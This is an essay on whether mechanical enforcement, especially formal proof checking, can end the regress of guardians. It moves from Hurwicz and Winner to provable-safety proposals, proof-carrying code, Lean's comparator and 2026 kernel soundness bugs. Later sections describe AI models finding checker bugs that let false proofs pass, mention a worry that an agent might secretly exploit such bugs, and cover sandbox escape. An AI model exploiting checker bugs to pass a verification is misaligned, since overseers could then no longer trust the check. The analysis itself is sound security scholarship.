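# Can mathematical verification end the regress of guardians?

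## The regress of guardians and the proposal to end it with a mechanism

A rule that people have reason to break needs an enforcer, usually a person or organisation with interests of its own. The enforcer may take a bribe, give in to a threat, or neglect the work. A second enforcer can watch the first, but the same doubt applies to the second. The *guardian regress* is the problem that every enforcer seems to need another to keep it honest. Political writers have known about it since antiquity, and economists took it up when they began to ask which sets of rules self-interested people would follow. One proposed solution, which some AI researchers now advocate with new tools, is to end the chain with a thing instead of a person, such as a lock, a tamper-resistant chip, or a short program that checks mathematical proofs. Nobody can bribe such a thing, so in theory nobody has to watch it for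 bribery.

The famous wording of the problem comes from the Roman satirist Juvenal, who asked who would guard the guardians themselves. He was writing about marriage. A husband who puts his wife under guard gains nothing, because the guards are no more trustworthy than he thinks she is. Leonid Hurwicz (2007) made the question the title of his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, and contrasts it with an exchange in Plato's *Republic*, written some five centuries before Juvenal. Socrates remarks that the guardians of the city must not get drunk, and his companion Glaucon agrees, adding that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. Hurwicz thinks the newspapers are enough to show that Glaucon was wrong. Officials do need oversight and get a good deal of it, but how far that oversight can work remains an open question.

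### Legal moves, illegal moves and the true game

Hurwicz shared the 2007 economics prize for mechanism design, the study of how to write rules that lead self-interested people to a chosen result. It relies mainly on game theory. A game lists the strategies open to each player and the payoff each receives from every combination of strategies. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Some economists conclude that a Nash equilibrium enforces itself and needs no policeman, because nobody can profit by departing from it.

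Hurwicz denies this because the usual analysis considers only the strategies the rules allow, and real people can also cheat. A player has a set *L* of legal strategies and a set *I* of illegal but feasible ones. The equilibrium condition says that, given what the others are doing, the player's equilibrium strategy is at least as good for the player as any other strategy in *L*. A strategy in *I* may still be better. Hurwicz calls the game that contains both sets the *true game*, since it is the one people are actually playing. Enforcement succeeds when the outcomes of the true game make illegal strategies less attractive than legal ones.

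A strict standard would require every illegal strategy to do worse than some legal one, whatever the other players do. Hurwicz finds this too strong, because a normally law-abiding person may lose by staying honest when everyone else cheats. A rule also does not produce its result by itself. A pension law specifies who should receive money, but the equilibrium on paper produces no pensions until somebody verifies the claims, collects the funds and pays them out.

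Suppose a warehouse worker can steal goods worth 100. If a guard reports the theft, the worker must return the goods and pay a fine of 300, so with an honest guard the worker does better not to steal. But the worker can also offer the guard 40 to look away. The worker then keeps 60 and the guard gains 40, so both do better than they would by following the rule. The same problem arises if a supervisor watches the guard, because the supervisor can take a share too: 40 for the worker and 30 each for the other two. All three still gain more from the theft than from honesty. Hurwicz describes a real agency that worked in much this way, where staff took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs.

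Each guard is another player in the true game, with illegal strategies of its own. If only a further guard can make those strategies unattractive, the chain of guards never ends. Hurwicz observes that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available." Fewer guardians are needed if each watches many people, but the capacity for guarding may still run out.

There is a practical difficulty beneath the formal one, because a designer has to know what the illegal strategies are to tell whether enforcement will succeed. Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2018), in *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future*, point to the drafting of the United States constitution, where well-informed delegates could not completely describe the actions open to the various players or agree on what outcomes a given set of rules would produce. They allow that some problems are tidier, such as the design of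 computer protocols. That exception explains part of the appeal of mechanical enforcement, since a designer can sometimes list every message a protocol permits and what follows from it. But the list may not cover everything once people can open the case, steal the password or bribe the operator.

### Where Hurwicz thinks the chain can stop

Hurwicz is more hopeful than Juvenal and describes several places where a chain of guardians may end. The first, which he calls "perhaps least important", is physical enforcement, and he gives two examples that do not rely on police. Some parking lots have devices that slash the tires of cars leaving by an unauthorised exit. Some tribes in Washington State, he says, used to punish a wrongdoer by leaving him without a boat on an island too far out for him to swim ashore.

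Hurwicz relies more on people he calls *intervenors*. These are guardians who sympathise with the rules, whose ethical standards rule out corruption, and who have enough power, money, charisma or public respect to discourage misconduct by those below them. Well-functioning societies try to choose judges and rulers from among them. On this reading, Glaucon assumed that every guardian was an intervenor. Hurwicz thinks intervenors exist but may be rare.

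Elections can help even where intervenors are missing. Suppose the officials who enforce a law are corrupt and so are their supervisors, but the supervisors are elected. Voters who suffer from the corruption can remove the supervisors from office, which gives the supervisors a selfish reason to discipline their staff. The voters then guard the supervisors, who guard the officials, who guard the voters. Hurwicz also imagines three guards in a circle, each watching another, a form of mutual enforcement that competes with the mechanical answer. Ambition sometimes gives unelected officials a similar incentive. The bribe-sharing agency was brought down by such officials, higher in the judicial system, who organised a sting that advanced their own careers.

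Conscience, votes and ambition all end the regress with people whose motives happen to be good enough for the time being, while the physical route ends it with something that has no motives. Hurwicz doesn't explain why he ranks the physical route so low, but the examples suggest that it suits only some rules. Spikes that slash tires can enforce a rule about which way cars may drive, but it is hard to think of a physical device that would stop an official from favouring a cousin.

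The island is less mechanical than it looks. Hurwicz names no particular case, but in 1994 a Washington State judge tried something close to it by letting a Tlingit tribal court banish two teenagers to islands off Alaska for beating and robbing a pizza delivery man. Houston reported in *Tribal Judge Admits Trouble With Banishment* that the two had travelled to nearby communities and that relatives visited often. The tribal judge conceded that supervision had faltered during the summer fishing season, when many residents were out on their boats. After about a year the sentencing judge ended the arrangement and sent both to prison, although Eng reported in *Judge Ends Tribal Banishment, Orders Teens To Prison* that the judge also saw dramatic improvement in them. The banishment had largely worked as reform but not as confinement, which depended on people to keep boats away.

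### Five tasks and six premises

The trouble on the islands came from treating enforcement as a single job when it is at least five: setting the rule, observing what people do, judging whether they broke the rule, imposing the consequence, and maintaining the apparatus that does the rest. Spikes at a parking exit combine observation, judgment and punishment, because they burst any tire that rolls over them the wrong way, including an ambulance's. The owner still chose which exit to close, and somebody has to replace the springs.

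Five terms help state the general proposal. An *agent* is a person, organisation or AI system that chooses actions based on its own goals, so others can bribe it, threaten it or mislead it about its duty. A *non-agentic mechanism* is a device or procedure that applies a fixed rule and has no goals or discretion. To *trust* something is to rely on it when its failure would go unnoticed or unprevented by any further check. The *trusted base* of a guarantee is everything that must be correct or honest for the guarantee to hold. A *terminus* is the point where a chain of enforcement can stop because nothing further has to guard the last link.

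The argument that a non-agentic mechanism can serve as the terminus then needs six premises:

1. Guards need guarding because they have interests and discretion.
2. A mechanism without interests or discretion needs no guard of that kind.
3. Such a mechanism can judge whether somebody kept a rule.
4. Its verdict can take effect without an agent to carry it out.
5. Nobody can alter, capture or disable the mechanism.
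6. The rule, and the picture of the world that the mechanism uses, are the right ones.

The conclusion needs all six claims. If an insider can reprogram the mechanism, someone must watch the insider, and a flawless enforcer of a bad rule may do more harm than a lax one. The claims about interests and discretion are the natural place to begin because they make the proposal intuitively attractive and can be tested against everyday machines.

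### A lock, a vending machine and a speed camera

| Task | Lock | Vending machine | Speed camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the rule | The owner decides who gets a key | The operator sets the price | Public authorities set the limit |
| Observing conduct | The pins meet the key | Sensors measure the coin | Sensors measure the car's speed |
| Judging it | The pins line up or they do not | The measurements match a coin or they do not | A computer compares speed with limit |
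| Imposing the consequence | The bolt stays shut | The product stays on the shelf | Police and courts impose fines and licence points |
| Maintaining the apparatus | Owner and locksmith | Operator and repairer | Road operator and camera supplier |

The first premise names an important reason for guarding guards but leaves out others. Even honest guards fall asleep, misread passes or misunderstand their orders. A mechanism that removes interests and discretion may leave all those other reasons in place. A lock will not let in a friend or take a bribe, as a night watchman might, but it opens for a thief who has copied the key. A vending machine covers the middle three tasks without help and sells to everyone on the same terms, but a metal disc of the right size and weight may fool it.

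England's variable speed cameras show how much that can matter. Electronic signs change the limit with conditions, and the camera has to apply the limit the driver saw. Simon Lightwood (2025) told Parliament in *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network* that some cameras and signs had been slightly out of sync. Some drivers had too little time to respond to a new limit, and the cameras recorded others as speeding when the limit had already changed. The fault had occurred about 2,650 times in some 6 million activations since 2021, or roughly one in 2,300, and not every faulty activation led to a penalty.

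That error rate is low, and no driver could have paid to avoid an error, but the fault lasted four years. It was discovered after someone challenged a speeding offence on the M5 motorway. The road operator, National Highways, then checked other sites and found that the problem was national. The mistake lay in the timing between two devices, and nothing in the minister's account suggests that the cameras measured speed badly. Few motorists would have thought to ask about that timing, but it was part of the trusted base, so they had been trusting it in the sense defined above.

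The repair also required considerable discretion. The operator told its supplier to stop passing data to the police. Police chiefs had forces cancel prosecutions in progress, whether or not the fault had affected them, so tens of thousands of drivers avoided speed awareness courses. In *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025), National Highways announced a data check to catch the error in future, which amounts to a second mechanism checking the first. The government also appointed a person to review the affair, according to the Department for Transport's *Independent review on the National Highways (NH) speeding enforcement issue*. The need to check the guardians' honesty had been replaced by a need to check the mechanism's correctness, which started a new regress.

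Using machines also shifts the need for honesty to the people who buy and run them. In Chicago, John Bills, a former assistant transportation commissioner, received ten years in federal prison for corruption over the city's contracts for red-light cameras, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Former City of Chicago Transportation Official Sentenced to Ten Years for Corruption*. Bills could help choose which cameras the city would have. The bribes came from Karen Finley, chief executive of the vendor Redflex, who funnelled cash to Bills and a friend, along with golf trips, hotels and meals. The same office's *Former Redflex CEO Sentenced To 30 Months For Corruption* reports Finley's 30-month sentence.

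### Incorruptible is not the same as neutral

Even if a device could not be bribed and made no mistakes, somebody would still have wanted it, paid for it and decided what it should do. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1980) argued that technical objects can embody politics, by which he meant "arrangements of power and authority", before anyone puts them to good or bad use.

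Winner's best-known illustration is a case of physical enforcement. The overpasses on Long Island's parkways were as low as nine feet at the curb, and buses were twelve feet tall. Robert Moses, who built public works across New York from the 1920s to the 1970s, had supposedly specified the height to keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who relied on buses, away from Jones Beach. Bernward Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced the story to two interviews in a biography of Moses, one of them given almost half a century after the events. Joerges also found that American parkways routinely excluded buses and trucks, and that other roads led to the beaches. If so, the bridges may have enforced nothing beyond an existing traffic rule.

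The general point does not depend on the bridges, and Winner's case of the McCormick reaper works in Chicago supports it better. In the middle 1880s the company spent about $500,000 on pneumatic moulding machines. They made worse castings at a higher cost than the skilled workers had, and the company abandoned them after three years. By then they had broken the moulders' union, as Cyrus McCormick II intended, so machines with no interests of their own had served one side of a labour dispute.

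A technology can have political effects that nobody intended. The mechanical tomato harvester cut Californian growers' costs by about five to seven dollars a ton, but only large farms could justify buying a machine that cost more than $50,000. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the end of the 1970s. Winner knew of nobody who claimed the engineers had plotted this.

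The most awkward point in Winner's essay for the proposal to end the regress with a mechanism is that people have the most freedom over a technology when they first introduce it. Afterwards the choice becomes fixed in equipment, investment and habit, much as a founding law does. An enforcer that nobody can capture or alter is attractive because later officials cannot turn it to their own purposes, but this also makes it hard for them to correct if the original choice was bad or has become outdated.

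Winner also describes technologies that seem to require a particular political arrangement, and gives the atom bomb as the clearest example. Winner argues that something so lethal requires a centralised, rigid chain of command, even in a democracy. The bomb therefore creates a need for a hierarchy of guardians rather than replacing one.

### The case from provable safety

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, would take control of nuclear weapons away from that hierarchy. They think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people in every area, will be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail the officers who hold the launch procedures. They don't think an AGI should hold the procedures either. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes building the exact conditions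 for each dangerous action into secure hardware, which would check them before the action could happen. Tegmark and Omohundro call this a provable contract. Compliance would rest on the physical impossibility of breaking the contract rather than on fear of a court.

A contract of this kind needs a way to tell safe programs from unsafe ones, and their method for doing so is the strongest version of the claim that a mechanism can end the regress. In their scheme, building a safe program takes four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the *specification* (a formal statement of the property the program must have), writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. People remain responsible for the specification, with AI helping them make it complete. AI systems, even untrusted ones, may do the rest. The program comes with its proof, a small checker tests the proof line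 by line, and the hardware runs the program only if the proof passes.

A sound proof checker gives the same verdict whether or not the AI that wrote the proof is aligned, meaning that its goals match what people want. Greater intelligence can help an AI deceive or bribe a human overseer, but against a sound checker it helps only in finding genuine proofs, which is what the overseer wants. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a verifier for the Metamath proof system that is 300 lines of Python. They say people would have to understand the specification and the checker, but not the proofs or the AI that found them. This is a bold claim because it leaves the AI, the most powerful component in the system, outside the trusted base.

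If the proposal works, an attacker would have to defeat a separate check at every stage of a plan. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a terrorist group that wants an AGI to design a virus, have it synthesised and spread it by drone. The design software would release only designs with a safety proof, data-centre chips would run only certified programs, and the synthesis machine and the drones would each require their own proof. Society would set the standards, as it does for new medicines, and the hardware would enforce them automatically. Further contracts, which Tegmark and Omohundro call meta-contracts, would govern changes to the rules, for instance by fixing a voting procedure.

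They then argue that only proof is enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Since a computer has only finitely many states, they reason, a safety property without a proof must have a violation somewhere, and a capable enough adversary may well find it. The inference is fair for a machine that the axioms describe completely, because if no proof exists, some behaviour that fits the description breaks the property. It shows less about a physical machine than it seems to, because a proof may exist that nobody has found, and a proof about the description protects people only as far as the description fits the machine.

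Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that much of the apparatus does not yet exist. Their list of open problems includes a formal account of tamper detection, because the security of the whole system depends on the hardware that checks the proofs. Chips can already erase their secret keys when they detect an intrusion, which stops a thief from taking over the device but also lets a saboteur shut it down. They repeat the story that for fifteen years the people in charge of the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles kept it set to eight zeros, which made it a formality. They also worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the officials who regulate it. They write that no amount of technical safety work will be enough if the first company to build a superintelligence can capture its national government.

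## How a proof checker removes the need to trust the prover

Tegmark and Omohundro can leave the AI outside the trusted base because checking a proof is usually far less work than finding one. Even if a proof took years of search and a good deal of luck to find, a checker only has to compare each step with a short list of rules. Similarly, anyone can confirm a stranger's sudoku solution in a minute or two by looking along the rows, columns and boxes, without knowing how the stranger found it.

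In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every statement of ordinary logic, whether a proof of it exists. The makers of a program that searches for proofs can therefore always add another technique to prove a few more theorems. Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) remark in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* that such programs tend to be "large and ugly" for this reason. A proof checker can stay small because it doesn't have to search for proofs.

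Writing a proof can take far longer than checking it. Lean is a programming language in which people write proofs that a computer can check, and contributors have spent years writing its main mathematical library, Mathlib. In Lean's published test results, the official checker takes about 34 minutes of processor time to check the whole library, and the fastest rival checker takes about one minute. Checking is fast only if the proof has a manageable length, though, and some true statements have only enormous proofs.

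### Five lines for p → p

A small example shows the whole procedure. The arrow means "if … then", so p → p reads "if p, then p". The logic has two axiom schemes, which are patterns that become axioms when somebody puts formulas in place of the capital letters. Logicians call them K and S:

- K: A → (B → A)
- S: (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))

There is also one rule, *modus ponens*, which lets anyone who has X and X → Y write down Y. The derivation takes five lines.

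| Line | Formula | Reason given | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (p → ((p → p) → p)) → ((p → (p → p)) → (p → p)) | S, with A = p, B = p → p, C = p | Do these substitutions turn S into line 1? |
| 2 | p → ((p → p) → p) | K, with A = p, B = p → p | Do these substitutions turn K into line 2? |
| 3 | (p → (p → p)) → (p → p) | Modus ponens, lines 2 and 1 | Does line 1 consist of line 2, an arrow and line 3? |
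| 4 | p → (p → p) | K, with A = p, B = p | Do these substitutions turn K into line 4? |
| 5 | p → p | Modus ponens, lines 4 and 3 | Does line 3 consist of line 4, an arrow and line 5? |

The answer is yes each time. The checker then compares the last line with the requested statement and accepts. It has substituted formulas for letters and compared strings of symbols, which requires no understanding of implication. The hard part was thinking to substitute p → p for B in line 1. Nothing about the goal suggests that substitution, but a clerk could check it once it is written down.

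The result is reliable because every instance of K and S is true whether its parts are true or false, and modus ponens derives only truths from truths. Each line must therefore be true, including the last, no matter who wrote it. If a forger changes line 4 to p → q, the line no longer fits K and the checker rejects it. If the forger changes every p to q, all five lines pass, but they now prove q → q, which fails the final comparison if the question was about p.

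The finder can thus be a stranger, an enemy or an AI system, as long as it supplies only the proof. Appel and colleagues point out that the axioms and the statement must come from a source the user trusts. An adversary who could add an axiom would add one that makes everything provable, and an adversary who could change the statement would prove something irrelevant. The test also doesn't measure whether a theorem is worth proving, so a machine could pass it repeatedly with trivial theorems like p → p.

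Working systems rarely write out every line like this. According to a post on the blog Mathematics and Computation (2016), their checkers instead examine a certificate, which is compact evidence that a full derivation exists. In the system that Appel and colleagues use, the certificate for this theorem is a one-line function that takes a proof of p and returns it. The checker only has to confirm that the function's input and output are of the right kind.

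### Two ways to keep the trusted part small

The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn conceived the proof language Automath in 1968. *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath* (Geuvers and Nederpelt, 2022) describes it as the first theorem prover that worked. A standard for later systems, the *de Bruijn criterion*, is named after him. A system meets it if a small independent program can recheck its proofs, which normally means that the system must store them in full. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) explains that someone who distrusts the system and everyone behind it can then write their own checker. They have to trust only that checker and the logic.

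Full proofs take up a lot of memory, which was a serious problem when Robin Milner worked on the proof assistant LCF at Stanford in 1972. The laboratory's computer could address little more than one megabyte, and dozens of researchers shared it. For the next version, built in Edinburgh, Milner decided to keep only the theorems and discard their proofs.

In the *LCF design*, "theorem" is a protected type of data, and only a small set of trusted functions can create a theorem. The logic above would need three. One returns any instance of K, another returns any instance of S, and the third takes the theorems X and X → Y and returns Y. A program can obtain the theorem p → p by calling these functions five times in the right order, and no record of the steps is kept. Other parts of the system can combine the three functions in any way, but the programming language doesn't run code that would create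 a theorem without them.

The LCF approach requires a sceptic to trust more than the de Bruijn criterion does. It leaves no certificate to check on another machine, so the sceptic has to trust the functions that ran at the time and the programming language that protected them. A contributor to *Proof verifier design*, a discussion on the forum of the Rocq proof assistant, adds that LCF-style cores often sit deep inside larger tools, with back doors for speed. They would prefer a separate program that accepts low-level steps from any source, including an AI model.

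Paulson is less impressed by the contrast and thinks supporters of the de Bruijn criterion have an air of moral superiority. To a mathematician who distrusts computers, an independent checker is still "a great heap of computer code". Paulson wants proofs that people can read as well, partly because readers can then notice when a definition is wrong. But few people will read a proof of several megabytes, and for proofs that long the choice is between trusting the prover and trusting a checker.

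A recent failure shows why the prover and the checker should be separate. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, from the teaching system Peano Lab, describes a 2026 audit of a sister system, Lambda Lab. Four defects combined to let Lambda Lab report a false proof of Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, which K, S and modus ponens are too weak to prove. The part of the program that built the proof had also determined whether it was finished. Peano Lab now stores the user's original statement separately and passes the finished certificate to a 234-line checker, which ignores whatever the proof-building part reports.

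### Code that arrives with its own proof

A checker becomes an enforcer when something happens, or fails to happen, because of its verdict. In 1997 Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, showed how to arrange this for software from strangers. An operating system may want to run somebody else's program inside its own memory, where one bad instruction could damage everything. It can insist on a digital signature from a trusted supplier, but Necula considers that weak because it rests on personal authority, and trusted people make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously. *Proof-carrying code* replaces the signature with a proof, in four steps:

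1. The host publishes a safety policy. It lists what foreign code may do and the conditions that make each operation safe. Reading from memory might require an address within a certain range.
2. The supplier compiles the program and works out its *verification condition*, a formula whose truth guarantees that the program obeys the policy. A fixed procedure goes through the instructions to build it. An instruction that reads memory adds the claim that the address is readable, and a branch adds a claim for each way the program could go. The supplier proves the formula and attaches the proof to the code.
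3. The host works out the verification condition again from the code it has received, and checks that the attached proof proves that formula.
4. If the proof passes, the host runs the program as often as it likes, without watching it.

The host works out the formula itself, so a supplier cannot get code accepted by attaching a valid proof of something easier. Necula also concludes that the package is tamper-proof without cryptography. Someone who alters the code in transit will usually change the formula, so the old proof fails. If the altered package still passes, the new code also obeys the policy. But the proof guarantees only what the policy covers. If the policy covers only memory access, an attacker could replace a network filter with one that lets the wrong traffic through, and attach a valid proof that it reads only permitted addresses.

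Proof-carrying code is the nearest thing to enforcement by proof alone. Nobody fines or arrests the supplier of unsafe code, because the code never runs. The host must still have no other way of starting it, and the host's owner must trust the policy, the procedure that produces the formula to be proved, and the checker. Appel and colleagues reduced the code a user had to trust to fewer than 2,700 lines, compared with 36,000 for an earlier proof-carrying system for Java. More of their code was needed to state the theorem than to check its proof, with 1,865 lines specifying what a safe program was, mostly by describing how the processor behaved.

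Researchers have recently brought the method to Linux, which lets users load small programs into the core of the operating system after a built-in verifier has checked them. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program writes twice to an 800-byte buffer. The first write fills between 0 and 800 bytes, and the second starts where the first stopped and may use only the remaining space, so together they cannot exceed 800 bytes. But the verifier tracks the second write's starting point and length separately, finds that each could be as high as 800, and rejects the program because the total might reach 1,600.

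With proof-carrying code, the verifier can instead state the condition under which the program would misbehave, namely that the program reaches this point and the second write goes past byte 800. Untrusted software outside the core then looks for a proof that this is impossible. The proof here has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Most of the steps deal with how the machine stores numbers. The idea is that if the first write used *s* bytes, the second ends at *s* + (800 − *s*), which is 800, so it cannot go past byte 800. A checker inside the core confirms the steps, and the verifier continues.

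Cai and colleagues assume that an attacker controls the certificate. They still have to trust the verifier that states the problem, a formal description of the machine's arithmetic, and the compiler, among other things. After finding 13 bugs in the existing checker, they wrote a replacement and proved it correct.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies Necula's idea to AI agents. The agent attaches a proof to each action it proposes, such as a payment or a booking, and a program called the Airlock carries out the action only if the proof shows that the action complies with an agreed contract. In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a trip. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, send the family's passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

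The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no qualifying rating, so the statement the agent must prove is false and the booking fails. Later a fraudulent email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, and that attempt fails in the same way. The Airlock blocks both actions without having to detect the agency's self-interest or the fraud. Ciliberto and colleagues leave the search for proofs to the agent because finding them is the hard part, and a harder task can require more reasoning from the agent without loosening the check. The family still has to trust the checker, the rest of the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does. The proof also shows only that the recorded rating is high enough, and that rating comes from an AI model both sides agreed to use.

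### How much checking a Lean proof needs

The reference manual for Lean sorts proofs by the intentions behind them. An *honest* proof may contain mistakes, but its author was trying to prove the theorem. A *malicious* proof is written to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system. The manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is sensible even if most of them are harmless, because the user can't tell in advance which ones are.

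The distinction matters because a Lean proof comes as a program. Unlike the five lines for p → p, which cannot harm their reader, a Lean file can contain code that runs while the computer is preparing the proof. That code can do anything, including attack the computer before the *kernel*, the small program that checks the steps, receives a proof. The manual therefore describes four increasingly strict checks.

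For everyday work, it is enough to see the two blue check marks that the editor shows beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. They protect against unfinished proofs, any direct use of `sorry` (a placeholder that lets an author leave a gap and carry on), and honest bugs in the tools that help people write proofs. The user still has to trust that the formal statement has its intended meaning, and that the people who wrote each imported library were honest, stated their theorems correctly and avoided unsound axioms.

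Lean still shows check marks beside a theorem that relies on an earlier theorem with a gap in its proof. The command `#print axioms` reveals such gaps because it lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and Lean treats an unfinished proof as an extra axiom. An ordinary proof should use at most three standard axioms, so any other axiom on the list is an assumption that someone has added. Even with this check, the user must trust the library authors to be honest.

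A dishonest author can write code that adds a theorem to Lean's records without sending it through the kernel. The tool lean4checker reads the stored proofs and runs them through the kernel again, which catches this trick and some bugs in Lean's own record-keeping. But it assumes the stored files are properly formed, and an attacker can make a malformed one. Building the project may also have already compromised the computer. According to the manual, users of this check must believe that the library authors are not "very cunningly malicious".

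For proofs that may be malicious, the manual recommends a tool called comparator. The user writes a challenge file that contains the statement and no proof, and the other side submits a solution file with both. As Lean's *Comparator* explains, the tool builds the files in a sandbox, which is meant to keep a program away from the rest of the computer, and exports the results in a simple format. It then checks three things:

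- The two statements match, along with every definition they depend on.
- The proof uses only the axioms that the user has permitted.
- The kernel accepts the proof.

The first of these tests catches an adversary who redefines a symbol to make a hard theorem easy. A stricter setting sends the proof to several independently written kernels, all of which must accept it. Lean now comes with five. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), disagreement between kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. Comparator was first used to judge competitions in which AI systems write proofs. It now also checks solutions that outsiders submit to a public benchmark, where, according to Lean, a problem counts as solved only if comparator accepts the solution.

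Challenges that leave a definition for the solver to fill in are easier to cheat. Suppose a challenge asks for a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The intended answer is "true" or "false", with a proof that it is correct. But the solver can answer "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove that it is equivalent to itself, and comparator accepts this. According to the tool's documentation, such answers always need a further check, possibly by a person.

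Even with comparator and several kernels, the manual lists six assumptions that remain:

- Lean's logic is sound, so its rules cannot prove a falsehood.
- The code that connects the parts of comparator is correct.
- The sandbox is secure.
- No bug affects all the kernels at once.
- The challenge file contains no human error and nothing misleading.
- The user has met all of comparator's requirements.

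One of those requirements is that the user has not already compiled the solution outside the sandbox, since doing so could have altered the challenge. The sandbox relies on the operating system and the hardware. The list does not include trusting the prover. However, an intelligent adversary has a better chance of escaping from the sandbox or finding a bug that all the kernels share, so the claim that intelligence helps only in finding genuine proofs, which is true of a perfect checker, is only approximately true of a real one.

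Premise 3 is that a mechanism without interests or discretion can determine whether someone followed a rule. For purely mathematical questions, this holds when the rule is to supply a proof of a given statement from given axioms. If a sound checker accepts the proof, the statement follows from the axioms. A rejection shows only that this proof fails, so the statement may still be true and someone else may later prove it.

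## Who checks the checker

A proof checker is a program, so it can have bugs. A *soundness bug* lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. One such bug is enough to ruin the checker's guarantee, because in ordinary logic a contradiction implies everything. Someone who gets the checker to accept a proof of `False`, the statement that is never true, can then prove any theorem. The regress of guardians may therefore restart, with a second program needed to check the first. In 2026 AI systems became good enough at finding soundness bugs to test this.

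### False proofs in 2026

For many years people found very few soundness bugs in Lean's checkers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of them in 2026, in Lean's official kernel, in third-party Lean checkers, and in other proof assistants. Breitner, who works on Lean's checkers, attributes the spike to powerful AI models.

Patrick Hulin found one of these bugs in the official kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and the developers released a fix on 22 July. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could use the bug only by running malicious code in the same process as the kernel, and such code already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect people who used comparator.

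Three days later Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Extensive testing had never found an exception. Kumar's file had no gaps, and the official kernel accepted it. So did nanoda, the main independent checker, which Chris Bailey had written in another programming language.

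Lean's creator, de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the file relied on two unrelated bugs. The official kernel skipped a check on part of one complicated kind of type definition. nanoda made that check but failed to verify a name elsewhere. The part that the official kernel didn't check contained an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False` and reported it on 28 July. The developers had a fix within an hour and released it the same day. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and the fix for it was a week old, so only an outdated copy of nanoda accepted the file. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

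In a March blog post, de Moura argued that independent kernels protect one another. After July, de Moura still recommended using them, since the false proof had needed a separate bug in each program, but added that users must keep both up to date. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns more bluntly that an attacker could exploit the bug even through comparator, and that a single proof could exploit it together with an unrelated bug in another checker.

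Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find more bugs in the official kernel, and nanoda caught all of the first batch. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists the repairs, including fixes for two soundness bugs, one of them the July bug, that affected people who used comparator without an external checker.

A later discovery cast more doubt on independent checking. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes a bogus proof that both the official kernel and nanoda accepted, apparently because both contained the same mistake. This time, fooling both checkers did not require combining two exploits. The first repair missed a second copy of the faulty code elsewhere in the official kernel, which had to be fixed separately. Lean's developers believed that Lean4Lean, another checker, did not have the bug.

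Some faults lay underneath the kernel. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an overflowing counter could corrupt the official kernel's memory and lead to a proof of `False`. Some official builds also used an old library for arithmetic with very large numbers, which could give wrong results in rare cases. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's usual check marks beside a tiny, nonsensical "proof" of a theorem that took Andrew Wiles years to prove. The fault was in the code Lean uses to cut up text. Trail of Bits, a security company, found it while testing GPT-5.6 for code review.

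De Moura expects more of this. Openwall (2026), a computer security site, quotes his comment on the Collatz file that AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." They have mostly done so because someone asked them to. Breitner discusses the worry that an AI agent told to prove a theorem might secretly look for a kernel bug instead, but he had not yet seen an agent try this unprompted.

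### Two checkers against one adversary

The case for a second checker is clearest when errors are random. If two checkers each wrongly accept one flawed proof in a million, and their errors are independent, both will accept the same flawed proof once in a trillion cases. In general, independent error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ give a joint rate of *p*₁ × *p*₂. This is a reasonable model of honest mistakes, because an author who makes one isn't trying to exploit the checkers' weaknesses.

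An adversary can study both programs before writing the proof, so the rarity of bad inputs hardly matters. The attack works if each checker has a bug that the adversary can find and one proof can trigger both. Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the chances that the two checkers contain such a bug. If these chances are independent, the attack succeeds with a probability of up to *q*₁ × *q*₂. If each is one half, the probability is at most one in four. A third independent checker of the same quality would lower this limit to one in eight, which is useful but much weaker than the protection against accidental errors.

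An attacker can't always combine exploits for two checkers, because a step that gets past one will normally fail in the other. The July bug made combining them possible because the official kernel ignored part of the file, and an attacker could fill that part with whatever the second checker would accept.

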